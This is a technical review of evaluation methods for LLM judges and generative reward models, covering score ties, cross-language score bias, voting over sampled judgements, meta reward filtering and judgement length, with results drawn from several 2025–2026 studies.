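Ranking fails when two responses get the same score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much harm this can do, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses each. Two responses came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 scored each response alone, from 0 to 100. Each response's stored reference score from an earlier evaluation served as the standard.

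GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied, compared with 16% under the reference scores. At least two responses shared GPT-5's top score in 99% of cases (an appendix gives this figure for a subsample of 500 prompts), so choosing the best of four nearly always meant drawing at random among tied responses. Choosing by GPT-5's scores achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that choosing by the reference scores would have achieved. Landesberg calls this share recovery.

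Landesberg then had GPT-5 directly compare 7,000 pairs of responses to test whether it could tell the tied ones apart. The prompt allowed a tie, but GPT-5 rarely chose it.

| | Scored separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct overall, with a tie counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 had given both responses the same score when it scored them separately, although their reference scores differed. When it compared those responses directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Guessing would have given 50%, so GPT-5 could detect a difference in many of the pairs it had tied.

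Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in two small tests with four responses per prompt, where the judge made all six possible comparisons. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% for direct comparison and 26.2% for separate scores. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% and 79.8%. Those 40 prompts can hardly be typical, because 79.8% is far above the 21% in the main test. In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, recovery was 51.3% for direct comparison and 20.7% for separate scores, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. The advantage of direct comparison is therefore well supported for two responses but uncertain for four.

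It is also uncertain how much of this applies to reward models that write a judgement, because Landesberg's prompt told GPT-5 to reply with a single number and no explanation. The 32-billion-parameter IRPM, which writes a judgement first, gave tied scores to 8.2% of pairs on average, from 5.0% on RewardBench to 11.3% on the preference part of PPE. Writing a judgement is probably not the only reason for the difference, since Landesberg's rate of ties fell to 19.4% on RewardBench 2, where the responses differ more.

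Direct comparison also has less of an advantage when there are fewer ties. Song and colleagues trained pairwise and pointwise versions of Qwen3-8B with equal numbers of rollouts, and the pairwise version led by only 0.9 to 1.9 points on average over RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Ties could account for all of that lead. The larger IRPM tied on about 7% of pairs on those two benchmarks, and each tie counts as half right, so resolving them with GPT-5's 78.5% accuracy would add about 2 points. Averaging several judgements of each response also removes most ties.

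### When a tie may be correct

A forced comparison carries the opposite risk of producing a winner when neither response is better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested this on 29 questions, each with one response by GPT-4o-mini and one by GPT-4o, chosen to be close in quality. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times in varying order. They also scored each response separately 50 times, from 1 to 10.

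GPT-4o-mini's mean scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 points, and GPT-4.1-mini's by only 0.36. When asked to compare the responses, both judges still picked winners, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for the pair. On the least stable question, the most common verdict made up only 44% of the total. Some of these differences were due to changes in the order of the responses rather than chance.

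Yagubyan's data don't establish the paper's conclusion that forced choice amplifies quality differences that don't exist, because they don't show that the differences were absent. The responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4, so the scale left little room to separate them. A single score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6. With 50 scores averaged per response, that noise alone would produce a mean gap of about 0.10, and the observed gaps were roughly two and four times that size. The significance test compared all of one model's responses with all of the other's, so it could only show that neither model scored consistently higher.

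The verdicts were also more consistent than the title suggests. The median question had a flip rate of 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, so on most questions the same response won almost every time. These consistent preferences could still be biased, particularly since GPT-4o-mini judged some of its own responses.

Landesberg could check the forced verdicts against reference scores, while Yagubyan could only check whether they were repeatable. Landesberg's result is therefore better evidence about what a tie means, and it suggests that many ties lose information. But the accuracy of GPT-5's comparisons fell from 94.1% for the largest differences in reference score to 66.3% for small ones. For even closer pairs, a tie may be the most accurate verdict. A developer can check a particular tie by having the model compare the responses several times in both orders. If the winner keeps changing,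 the tie was probably right.

### The same answer in 23 languages

Overall agreement with a reference can make scores look more comparable between queries than they are. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The published figures imply that GPT-5's average score for each prompt correlated with the reference's average at about 0.53. GPT-5's scores therefore matched the reference more closely on which prompts had received good responses than on which response to a prompt was best. This could mean that the two share a scale, or just that both give lower scores on the same kinds of prompt.

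A common scale is hard to test directly, because nobody knows whether a particular poem and a particular Java function deserve the same score. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using translations. Four prompted judges and four scalar reward models scored RewardBench queries and responses in English and in human translations into 22 other languages. The content was the same in every language, so the scores should have been the same too.

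The prompted judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The scalar models showed a similar pattern, but English scored lowest. Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. For the scalar models, the rank correlation between the amount of web text and the score was −0.81.

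Pairwise accuracy doesn't reveal any of this, because both responses in a pair are in the same language and their scores shift together. One of the scalar models ranked 93% of English safety pairs correctly and 87% of Ukrainian ones, but a single cutoff for both languages let through 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One query asked why free speech leads to hate speech. In both languages, the model correctly preferred the response that challenged the premise, but it scored the worse response −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed the cutoff.

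Reasoning in writing before scoring didn't remove the bias. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode gave average scores that differed between languages by up to 1.28 points on safety queries and 0.71 on harder chat queries, compared with 0.63 and 0.55 for GPT-4.1-mini. Song and colleagues built their largest IRPM on Qwen3-32B, and IRPM's reward doesn't penalize a shift that affects both responses' scores equally.

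Zhou and colleagues suspected that models give higher scores when they are less certain. Languages that were harder for the models to predict did get higher scores, but within a single language, chat responses that were harder to predict mostly got lower scores. Uncertainty is therefore at most part of the explanation.

Correcting each language's scores by a fixed amount reduced the differences in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. To apply this correction, the developer must know which language a text is in. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Applying the English cutoff to such prompts raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 75%.

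Score shifts between languages are also unusually easy to correct, because researchers can measure them using translations. That method couldn't reveal whether a model scores poems half a point higher than legal summaries of equal quality, because a poem can't be translated into a legal summary. The experiment shows that high accuracy on pairs can't rule out such shifts between subjects, though it doesn't show that they exist.

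### Marks for students' work

People do agree on absolute scores in some settings, such as marking exams with a detailed scheme. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do the same. They collected 224 solutions by high-school students to 14 maths problems, and experts marked each solution step by step. The models marked the same solutions using the reference answer and the marking scheme, so their task was easier than that of a reward model without either. For comparison, the same experts and models also marked 224 solutions written by language models.

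| Judge | Mean squared error, students' solutions | Mean squared error, models' solutions | Students' marks off by 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 1.42 | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 1.24 | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 2.55 | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 48.7% |

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences from the experts' marks. Gemini 3 Pro's mean squared error of 2.96 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.7 marks. When a second person marked 50 of the students' solutions, the mean squared error was 0.18, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.4 marks, and the two people gave the same mark 82% of the time. No model matched the experts' mark more than 38% of the time.

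Mao and colleagues examined the 64 solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two marks. In 26 of them, the disagreement was over how many marks to deduct for an error. The model often gave partial credit for work that followed from a miscalculation, while the human markers applied the scheme strictly. Describing a scale in words therefore doesn't ensure that a model will apply it as people do, even when the description is far more specific than IRPM's score bands.

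Reward models mostly score text written by other models, so the smaller errors in the middle column are more relevant to them. Gemini 3 Pro's typical error in that column was still about 1.1 marks. These judges were prompted, and training a model on expert marks might bring it closer to the experts' scale.

### Finer scales

The simplest remedy for ties is a scale with more possible scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score chosen and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts on both a 1-to-5 and a 1-to-10 scale. The results depended heavily on the model.

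| Judge and scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A finer scale only helps if the model can detect finer differences. With Llama, the finer scale raised correct rankings by 11.1 points and incorrect ones by 4.3, so it mostly turned ties into correct rankings. With InternLM, it raised correct rankings by 17.4 points and incorrect ones by 17.8, which is no better than breaking the ties at random.

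Hu and colleagues chose a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps for CE-RM, which gives 21 possible scores. In preliminary tests, they found that steps of 0.1 often produced scores that didn't fit the evidence in the judgement, though they give no figures. This may be because a judgement can contain a reason to give a response a 7 rather than an 8, but rarely a reason to prefer 7.3 to 7.4. They also chose their first training examples to spread the scores as evenly as possible, which should discourage the model from giving nearly every response an 8.

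That spread may matter more than the number of possible scores. In Landesberg's simulation, rounding continuous scores to 20 values lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding them to 5 values lowered it to 40.8%. Landesberg blames GPT-5's ties largely on its use of only 20 values, but the main problem was probably that it used the same few scores for responses to the same prompt.

### Scores from probabilities and activations

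A printed score also discards information that the model has already computed. Before writing the score, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including each possible score. Girrbach and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate an expected score:

expected score = Σ k · P(k)

Here k runs over the scores on the scale, and P(k) is the probability that the model writes k. Suppose two responses get these probabilities:

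| Response | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7 | 0.6 + 4.2 + 2.4 = 7.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7 | 1.8 + 4.2 + 0.8 = 6.8 |

If the model always writes its most likely score, the responses tie at 7, but A has the higher expected score. Expected scores are also the same on every run, because calculating them involves no sampling.

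The researchers tried two other methods. The first scores a response by the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good. The second is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes the text), with weights trained on preference data. The table gives average accuracy over ten benchmarks of response pairs, with ties between printed scores broken at random.

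| Judge | Printed score, 1 to 10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Expected scores improved three of the five judges by 4 to 6 points. They failed completely with Prometheus, which didn't follow the instruction to answer with only a number. Qwen3 14B also did worse with them. When it ranked 22 responses to the same prompt, its expected scores had a correlation of −0.15 with the reference ranking. The probe of its activations reached 0.46, so the activations contained useful information that the score probabilities didn't reflect. A developer would have to test expected scores on each new model before relying on them.

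All three methods read the score straight after the prompt, whereas a generative reward model writes a judgement first. Once it has written that a response could make someone ill, almost all the probability may fall on one or two low numbers. The expected score would then add little, and it would vary between runs again because the judgement does. The method still worked after a written judgement in Lee and colleagues' yes-or-no checks, but they averaged ten checks per solution.

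Using expected scores instead of printed ones made little difference to how well the ratings matched absolute ratings by people and GPT-4. The average correlation was 0.59 for Phi-4, 0.60 for Llama and 0.64 for Selene-1, all within 0.01 of the figure for printed scores. Phi-4's probe reached only 0.46. Girrbach and colleagues say that the calibration problem is effectively solved because developers can shift and rescale such scores freely. But a developer still has to know the right shift, and the experiment with 23 languages suggests that one shift won't suit all queries.

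Calibration means adjusting scores to match known quality, for example by turning an 8 into a 6 if experts give such responses a 6 on average. If the adjustment never reverses the order of two scores, it can't correct a wrong ranking or break a tie. When Landesberg applied such an adjustment to five judges, their overall correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed, falling by 0.3 points.

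Putting scores for different kinds of query on a common scale would require adjusting the scores for each kind separately, based on responses whose individual scores are reliable. Hu and colleagues suggest including a few such responses in training as anchors, though they trained CE-RM without any.

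## Sampling several judgements and combining their scores

Voting@k makes use of the variation in a generative reward model's scores from run to run. The model writes k judgements of each response, and a program adds up the scores:

S_i* = S_i,1 + S_i,2 + … + S_i,k

Here S_i,j is the score that response i gets in the j-th judgement. If eight judgements give a response 7, 7, 8, 7, 6, 7, 8 and 7, its total is 57. Some developers use the average instead (7.125 in this example), which ranks the responses in the same order.

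Liu and colleagues expected voting to help in another way besides breaking ties. DeepSeek-GRM writes new criteria for each of the k judgements, and many lists of criteria should together cover more of what matters in a response than one list does.

A scalar model can't gain from voting, because it gives a response the same score every time, and adding up k identical scores leaves the ranking unchanged. CLoud writes a new critique each time, but its reward head produces almost the same score whatever the critique contains. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt CLoud on Gemma 2 27B, eight samples raised its average accuracy over four benchmarks from 68.5% to 68.8%. This small gain isn't necessarily a weakness, because a score that hardly varies has little noise to remove. With a single sample, CLoud was more accurate than DeepSeek-GRM, which scored 67.9%.

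### Noise, ties and bias

An invented example shows what voting can correct. Suppose a model scores two responses separately. It gives the better one a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and the worse one a 7 with probability 0.8 and an 8 with probability 0.2.

With one judgement each, the better response wins only if it gets an 8 and the other gets a 7, which happens 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. The scores tie 56% of the time, and the worse response wins the remaining 12%. If a coin flip settles each tie, the ranking is right 60% of the time.

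| Judgements per response | Right | Tie | Wrong | Right, with ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 56% | 12% | 60% |
| 8 | 73% | 15% | 12% | 81% |
| 32 | 95% | 2% | 3% | 96% |

The model's average scores for the two responses are 7.4 and 7.2. Over k judgements, the expected gap between the totals is 0.2k, while the standard deviation of that gap is √(0.4k), which grows more slowly. With one judgement, the expected gap is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.63. With 32, they are 6.4 and 3.6, so the totals rarely reverse the order of the averages.

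Wrong rankings are as common with eight judgements as with one. The improvement from sampling up to eight judgements comes entirely from ties that become correct rankings.

If the two distributions are swapped, the worse response has the higher average, as could happen when the model scores padded responses too highly. Sampling more judgements then makes the ranking less accurate. It is correct 40% of the time with one judgement per response, 19% with eight, and only 4% with 32.

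Voting removes noise and ties but leaves any bias that the judgements share. With unlimited samples, a model's accuracy would equal the share of pairs that its average scores rank correctly. On code, where DeepSeek-GRM's single judgements were no better than chance, its accuracy was still 50.0% with eight judgements and 49.9% with 32.

### What DeepSeek-GRM gained

Liu and colleagues report that voting raised DeepSeek-GRM-27B's average accuracy from 67.9% with one randomly sampled judgement to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32.

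A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next token, which is known as greedy decoding. The voting experiments and the 67.9% baseline both used a temperature of 0.5. With greedy decoding, the same model scored 69.9% from one judgement. Voting over eight judgements scored 0.7 points higher than that, and voting over 32 scored 1.1 points higher.

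| Model | Greedy | One random sample | Voting@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judge | 67.8% | 67.0% | 67.6% |
| CLoud | 68.7% | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, fine-tuning only | 68.8% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9% | 67.9% | 70.6% |

The pairwise judge picks a winner in each sampled judgement, and the final choice is the response with the most wins. Voting over eight samples did slightly worse than using a single greedy judgement.

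Much of DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy gain from voting only recovered the accuracy lost by switching from greedy decoding to random sampling. On RMB, for example, the model scored 69.0% with greedy decoding, 64.4% with one random sample, and 69.5% with voting over eight samples.

Liu and colleagues conclude that their training method makes a model benefit more from voting, but the size of this effect also depends on the baseline. The full model gained 2.7 points over one random sample, and the version without reinforcement learning gained 1.5. Over greedy decoding, they gained 0.7 and 0.5. A version of DeepSeek-GRM that wrote no criteria also gained 0.5 points over greedy decoding, rising from 67.5% to 68.0% with eight votes, so drawing many lists of criteria seems to add equally little.

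Greedy decoding isn't always the stronger baseline. In the invented example, 7 is the most likely score for both responses, so a model that always gave its most likely score would rate them equally every time. Temperature 0 also doesn't make every judge fully repeatable. In Yagubyan's tests of two OpenAI models, it reduced the rate of changed verdicts by 43 to 79%. But a developer who can run only one judgement can use greedy decoding without extra compute, so a test of voting should include it.

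Increasing the number of judgements from eight to 32 quadrupled the computation and added another 0.4 points. The model can write its judgements in parallel, so producing more of them need not take much longer.

### A second model that chooses the judgements

Plain voting counts a careless judgement as much as a careful one. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a meta reward model to rate each judgement, and they drop the low-rated ones before adding up the scores.

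The meta reward model is a scalar model built on Gemma 2 27B. It is trained on judgements, each labelled correct if it gave the highest score to the best response and incorrect otherwise. Some of these judgements come from the first stage of DeepSeek-GRM's training, excluding the hinted ones. Others come from the finished DeepSeek-GRM, so that the meta reward model learns from the kind of text it will rate. If it assigns probability p to a judgement being correct, its loss is −log p when the judgement is correct and −log(1 − p) when it isn't.

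In use, the program keeps the better-rated half of the judgements. Suppose response A is better than response B, and DeepSeek-GRM writes four judgements:

| Judgement | Score for A | Score for B | Meta reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |

Adding the scores from all four judgements gives A 26 and B 28, so B wins. Keeping only judgements 1 and 3 gives A 15 and B 12, so A wins.

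With this filter, DeepSeek-GRM scored 72.0% from eight judgements and 72.8% from 32, compared with 70.6% and 71.0% for plain voting. The filter's gain over plain voting was larger than plain voting's gain over the greedy result.

Some of that gain comes from the meta reward model rather than from writing more text. This second 27-billion-parameter model is trained on labels of which response is better, and it can hardly predict whether a verdict is correct without also assessing the responses. It may therefore work partly as an ordinary scalar reward model, selecting the judgements whose verdicts match its own assessment.

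Two results suggest this. Keeping only the best-rated of 32 judgements, without any averaging, gave 71.5% accuracy, higher than adding up the scores of all 32. On PPE Correctness, most of the filter's benefit came from checkable instructions, where it raised accuracy from 61.0% to 70.4%. DeepSeek's scalar model had also beaten DeepSeek-GRM on those instructions, by 6.2 points. But on code, where the scalar model had its largest lead, the filter added only 0.9 points, so the meta reward model can't simply be reproducing the scalar model's preferences.

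Averaging still helped on RMB, where keeping one judgement gave 65.2% and keeping 16 gave 70.3%. To separate the two effects, a developer could combine one greedy judgement with the score of a scalar model trained on the same labels, and compare the result with the 72.8%.

### Thirty-two judgements or a larger model

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a developer should use computation for more judgements or for a larger reward model. They trained versions of DeepSeek-GRM with 236 and 671 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench.

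| Model | Judgements | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 236B | 1 | 85.3% |
| 27B | 1 | 86.0% |
| 671B | 1 | 88.4% |
| 27B | 32 | 88.5% |
| 27B with meta reward model | 8 | 89.8% |

With 32 judgements, the 27B model matched a model about 25 times its size. But the larger models learned from only 50,000 example judgements and had no reinforcement learning, because computing resources were limited. The 27B model learned from almost four times as many examples and then had reinforcement learning. The 236B model did worse than the 27B model even when each gave only one judgement, which suggests that the difference in training mattered.

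Thirty-two judgements from the 27B model take over 20 times as much computation as one judgement of the same length from the 671B model. This is because the 27B model uses all its parameters for each token, whereas the 671B model is a mixture of experts and uses only about 37 billion. The smaller model's advantage is that it needs far less memory.

More recent evidence suggests that size alone brings modest gains too. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 chose the better response 69.8% of the time when it scored the responses together. It beat a 7-billion-parameter model by 3.0 points, but a scalar model with 8 billion parameters did just as well. The large models in that test had not been trained as judges, so nobody has yet compared voting with size using equally well-trained models.

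### How much comes from broken ties

Voting helped IRPM and CE-RM more than it helped DeepSeek-GRM. Song and colleagues raised the 32-billion-parameter IRPM's average from 77.2% to 79.6% with two judgements per response and 81.4% with eight. Its average rate of ties fell from 8.2% to 2.3% with two judgements and 0.47% with eight. Song and colleagues name the ties as a key reason voting worked so well.

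The published figures limit how much of the gain broken ties can explain. A tie counts as half right, so breaking it correctly adds half a point and breaking it incorrectly subtracts half a point. If every broken tie went the right way, the gain would be half the drop in the tie rate.

| Benchmark | One judgement | Voting@8 | Gain | Most that ties could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 79.6% | 84.8% | 5.2 | 2.4 |
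| JudgeBench | 74.6% | 77.7% | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 91.2% | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| PPE Preference | 64.3% | 66.1% | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 70.0% | 77.3% | 7.3 | 4.8 |

On three of the five tests, the gain is larger than breaking ties could explain. With the tests weighted as in the overall score, breaking every tie correctly would add at most 3.6 of the 4.2 points. When Landesberg had GPT-5 settle ties by direct comparison, it was right on 78.5% of them. At that rate, breaking ties would account for about 2.0 points, roughly half the gain.

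The rest of the gain must come from pairs that one judgement ranked wrongly and eight combined ranked correctly. IRPM judges each response in a separate run, so noise in both scores affects the comparison. DeepSeek-GRM may have had less to gain because it usually scores the responses together in one judgement and its training penalised ties. If IRPM's single judgement was also a random sample, its gain would be smaller when measured against a single greedy judgement.

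A simple experiment would show how much ties contribute to the change in accuracy from sampling several judgements. It would use one judgement per response to sort the pairs into right, tied and wrong, then sample eight new judgements per response and measure the change in accuracy within each group. The eight judgements must be new because reusing the first would let it influence both the sorting and the result.

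Another useful test would be to break the ties with a method that needs fewer judgements, such as expected scores, which need only one, and see how much of voting's advantage remained. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that when a model writes out its reasoning before scoring, the expected score is often close to the most likely one, so expected scores may break few ties for such models.

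CE-RM-4B also improved, and Hu and colleagues measured its single judgement at temperature 0, so its gains don't start from a random sample.

| Benchmark | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 74.6% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| RM-Bench | 79.8% | 81.9% | 83.2% |
| PPE Correctness | 69.7% | 73.1% | 75.0% |
| JudgeBench | 73.7% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
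| Average | 77.4% | 79.2% | 80.2% |

Hu and colleagues point out that the gains are largest on RM-Bench, PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, where the scoring makes no special allowance for ties. If a tie there counts as a mistake, breaking it at random would earn, on average, half the credit for a correct answer. Some of the 2.8-point gain could then come from chance rather than better judgement.

### Errors that the samples share

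Voting works best when the judgements contain different mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how far this holds for repeated samples from one model. They had each model choose between two responses several times at a temperature of 0.7 and took the majority verdict.

One model of voting gives each query its own probability q that a sampled verdict is right. If q is 0.7 for every query, a majority of five verdicts will be right 84% of the time. If q is instead close to 1 for 70% of the queries and close to 0 for the others, a single verdict is still right about 70% of the time on average. Voting then adds almost nothing, because repeated verdicts on the same query are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

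The correlation ρ measures how close a model is to this second situation. It is 0 if q is the same for every query and 1 if every q is either 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues describe the spread of q with a beta distribution:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the accuracy of one verdict. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading pairs, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax's models. For a judge with p = 70%, the formula gives a majority of five an accuracy of 70.0% when ρ is 0.95 and 70.7% when ρ is 0.68.

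These predictions differed from the measured results on LLMBar by a median of 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independent mistakes. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one verdict, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

The verdicts in this study had no ties to break, so the study doesn't rule out larger gains from adding up scores. It does suggest why eight votes improved DeepSeek's pairwise judge so little.

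Using different models instead of one model repeatedly helps less than might be expected. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Each item had labels from 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation φ between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

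effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the formula gives 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Better weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when the weighting method could use the correct answers. On RewardBench pairs, the nine models were again worth about two votes. By the same formula, five verdicts from one model with a ρ of 0.95 are worth 1.04 votes.

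Newer models show the same limit. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) studied 23 pairs of AI systems for which human votes clearly favoured one system, and counted how many verdicts a judge model needed to reach the same conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, often fewer than human voters needed. But Claude Opus 5.5 did not match the human preference on 8 pairs at any number of verdicts tested, and GPT-6 Luna did not on 16. More verdicts from the same judge wouldn't help when its overall preference is the opposite of people's. The study compared whole systems rather than repeatedly judging one response, but a stable bias has the same effect in both cases.

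Rerunning a judge also gives a misleading impression of how accurate its scores are. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, scored the same outputs ten times with one judge and also with three different judges. Scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between reruns. Part of the variation between judges was a constant offset, which doesn't change how responses are ranked. For example, one judge averaged 0.898 and another 0.823 on the same measure. Still, a developer who looked only at the ten reruns would see little sign that the judges disagreed.

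*CyclicJudge* (2026) expresses this in a formula for the variance of an average benchmark score. The part due to the judges' biases is:

(σ_γ² / K) · (K_tot − K) / (K_tot − 1)

Here σ_γ² is the variance of the judges' biases, and K is the number of judges used out of a pool of K_tot. Using more judges reduces this term, which reaches zero when K equals K_tot, but collecting more responses to score does not. The scores can still be biased when the term is zero, because the formula defines each judge's bias relative to the average of the pool. It therefore leaves out any bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

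### Where to spend extra judgements

The number of judgements, k, can vary between responses. A wrong answer to 2 + 2 may get the same score every time, while scores for advice on leadership vary widely. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) proposes judging responses with noisier scores more often. At each step, the method judges the response with the largest σ_i²/n_i, where σ_i² is the variance of its scores and n_i is the number of judgements it already has. The variances aren't known in advance, so the method first judges every response a few times to estimate them.

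Suppose two responses have score variances of 0.2 and 1.8, and the developer can sample 20 judgements in total. Splitting them equally gives standard errors of 0.14 and 0.42. Giving the first response two judgements and the second 18 makes both standard errors 0.32, so the larger error shrinks by a quarter. On real preference data, Saha and colleagues reached the same worst-case error with almost half as many judgements as the closest practical alternative.

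Their method treats each score as the true score plus noise that averages to zero, so the "true score" it estimates is the judge's long-run average, including any bias. It is also designed to estimate every score accurately, which isn't quite the same as choosing the best response. If one response gets 9 every time and another gets anything from 2 to 5, the method uses most of its judgements on the second, although that response has no chance of being chosen. For best-of-N sampling, it would make more sense to use them on responses whose averages are close to the top.

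A developer can also choose whether to use the same list of criteria for every judgement or draw a new list each time. For CE-RM, the variance between judgements under one list was 0.181, and drawing a new list each time added another 0.260. Averaging four judgements under the same list would reduce only the first of these, leaving a variance of 0.260 + 0.181/4 = 0.305. Averaging four judgements under four different lists would reduce both, leaving 0.441/4 = 0.110.

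The developer can write four lists per query and judge every response once under each, so that all the responses face the same standards. Giving each response its own four lists would bring back the problem of different standards. For eight responses, the shared lists require 32 judgements, the same number as judging each response four times under a single list.

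## Letting the model write a longer judgement

Besides generating more judgements for voting, a developer can use extra computation to make each judgement longer. The model may write only a score, or a short judgement of up to a few hundred tokens. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, may write thousands of tokens, usually in hidden text before the visible answer. Some models, such as Qwen3, have a thinking mode that a developer can turn on or off.

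Most experiments on length used judges that compare two responses, so their results may not hold for a model that scores one response alone.

### A score with no judgement

Song and colleagues ran the most direct test on isolated scoring. They trained a second version of the 8-billion-parameter IRPM to output only the score. Its prompt kept the six criteria and the score bands but didn't ask for a judgement.

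| Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, judgement first | 73.1% | 62.0% | 67.6% |
| Trained, score only | 76.8% | 66.4% | 71.6% |
| Trained, judgement first | 77.9% | 70.0% | 74.0% |

Writing a judgement added 2.4 points. The score-only version still gained about 4.0 points over the untrained model, compared with 6.4 for the full model, so most of the benefit of training didn't depend on a written judgement. Most of the 2.4 points came from JudgeBench, where the gap amounts to about 13 of 350 pairs and could be partly due to chance. Some of the difference may also come from ties, if a model that writes only a number repeats the same few scores, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's test.

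The score-only model may also have written more than a score. Qwen3-8B is a hybrid model, and Song and colleagues list the untrained version as "thinking", but they don't say whether thinking mode stayed on in the score-only version. If it was off, the 2.4 points measure what a judgement adds over no text. If it was on, the model could reason in hidden text before giving its score, and the 2.4 points only measure what a visible judgement adds to that reasoning. Repeating the test with thinking mode off in both versions would remove this ambiguity.

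An untrained model with no thinking mode can gain much more from writing before it gives its verdict, because it has no other chance to reason in words. The Llama model that Mahan and colleagues prompted is one example.

### Where long reasoning helps

Liu and colleagues tried DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as a judge on 300 items sampled from RewardBench. Its results were much more uneven than those of DeepSeek-GRM-27B on the full benchmark.

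| RewardBench | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-GRM-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 95.6% | 83.8% |
| Safety | 73.3% | 88.0% |
| Overall | 84.9% | 86.0% |

The overall difference is too small to be meaningful with 300 items, but the differences on reasoning and safety are much larger. Long reasoning probably explains much of R1's lead on maths and code. R1's weakness on safety may instead come from its lack of training as a judge, since it may have had a different standard for when a response should refuse.

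DeepSeek-GRM's own judgements followed a similar pattern. During reinforcement learning, they lengthened most on reasoning queries and became slightly shorter on safety queries. Since the reward didn't directly depend on length, this suggests that extra text was more useful for checking a calculation than for deciding whether a request was dangerous.

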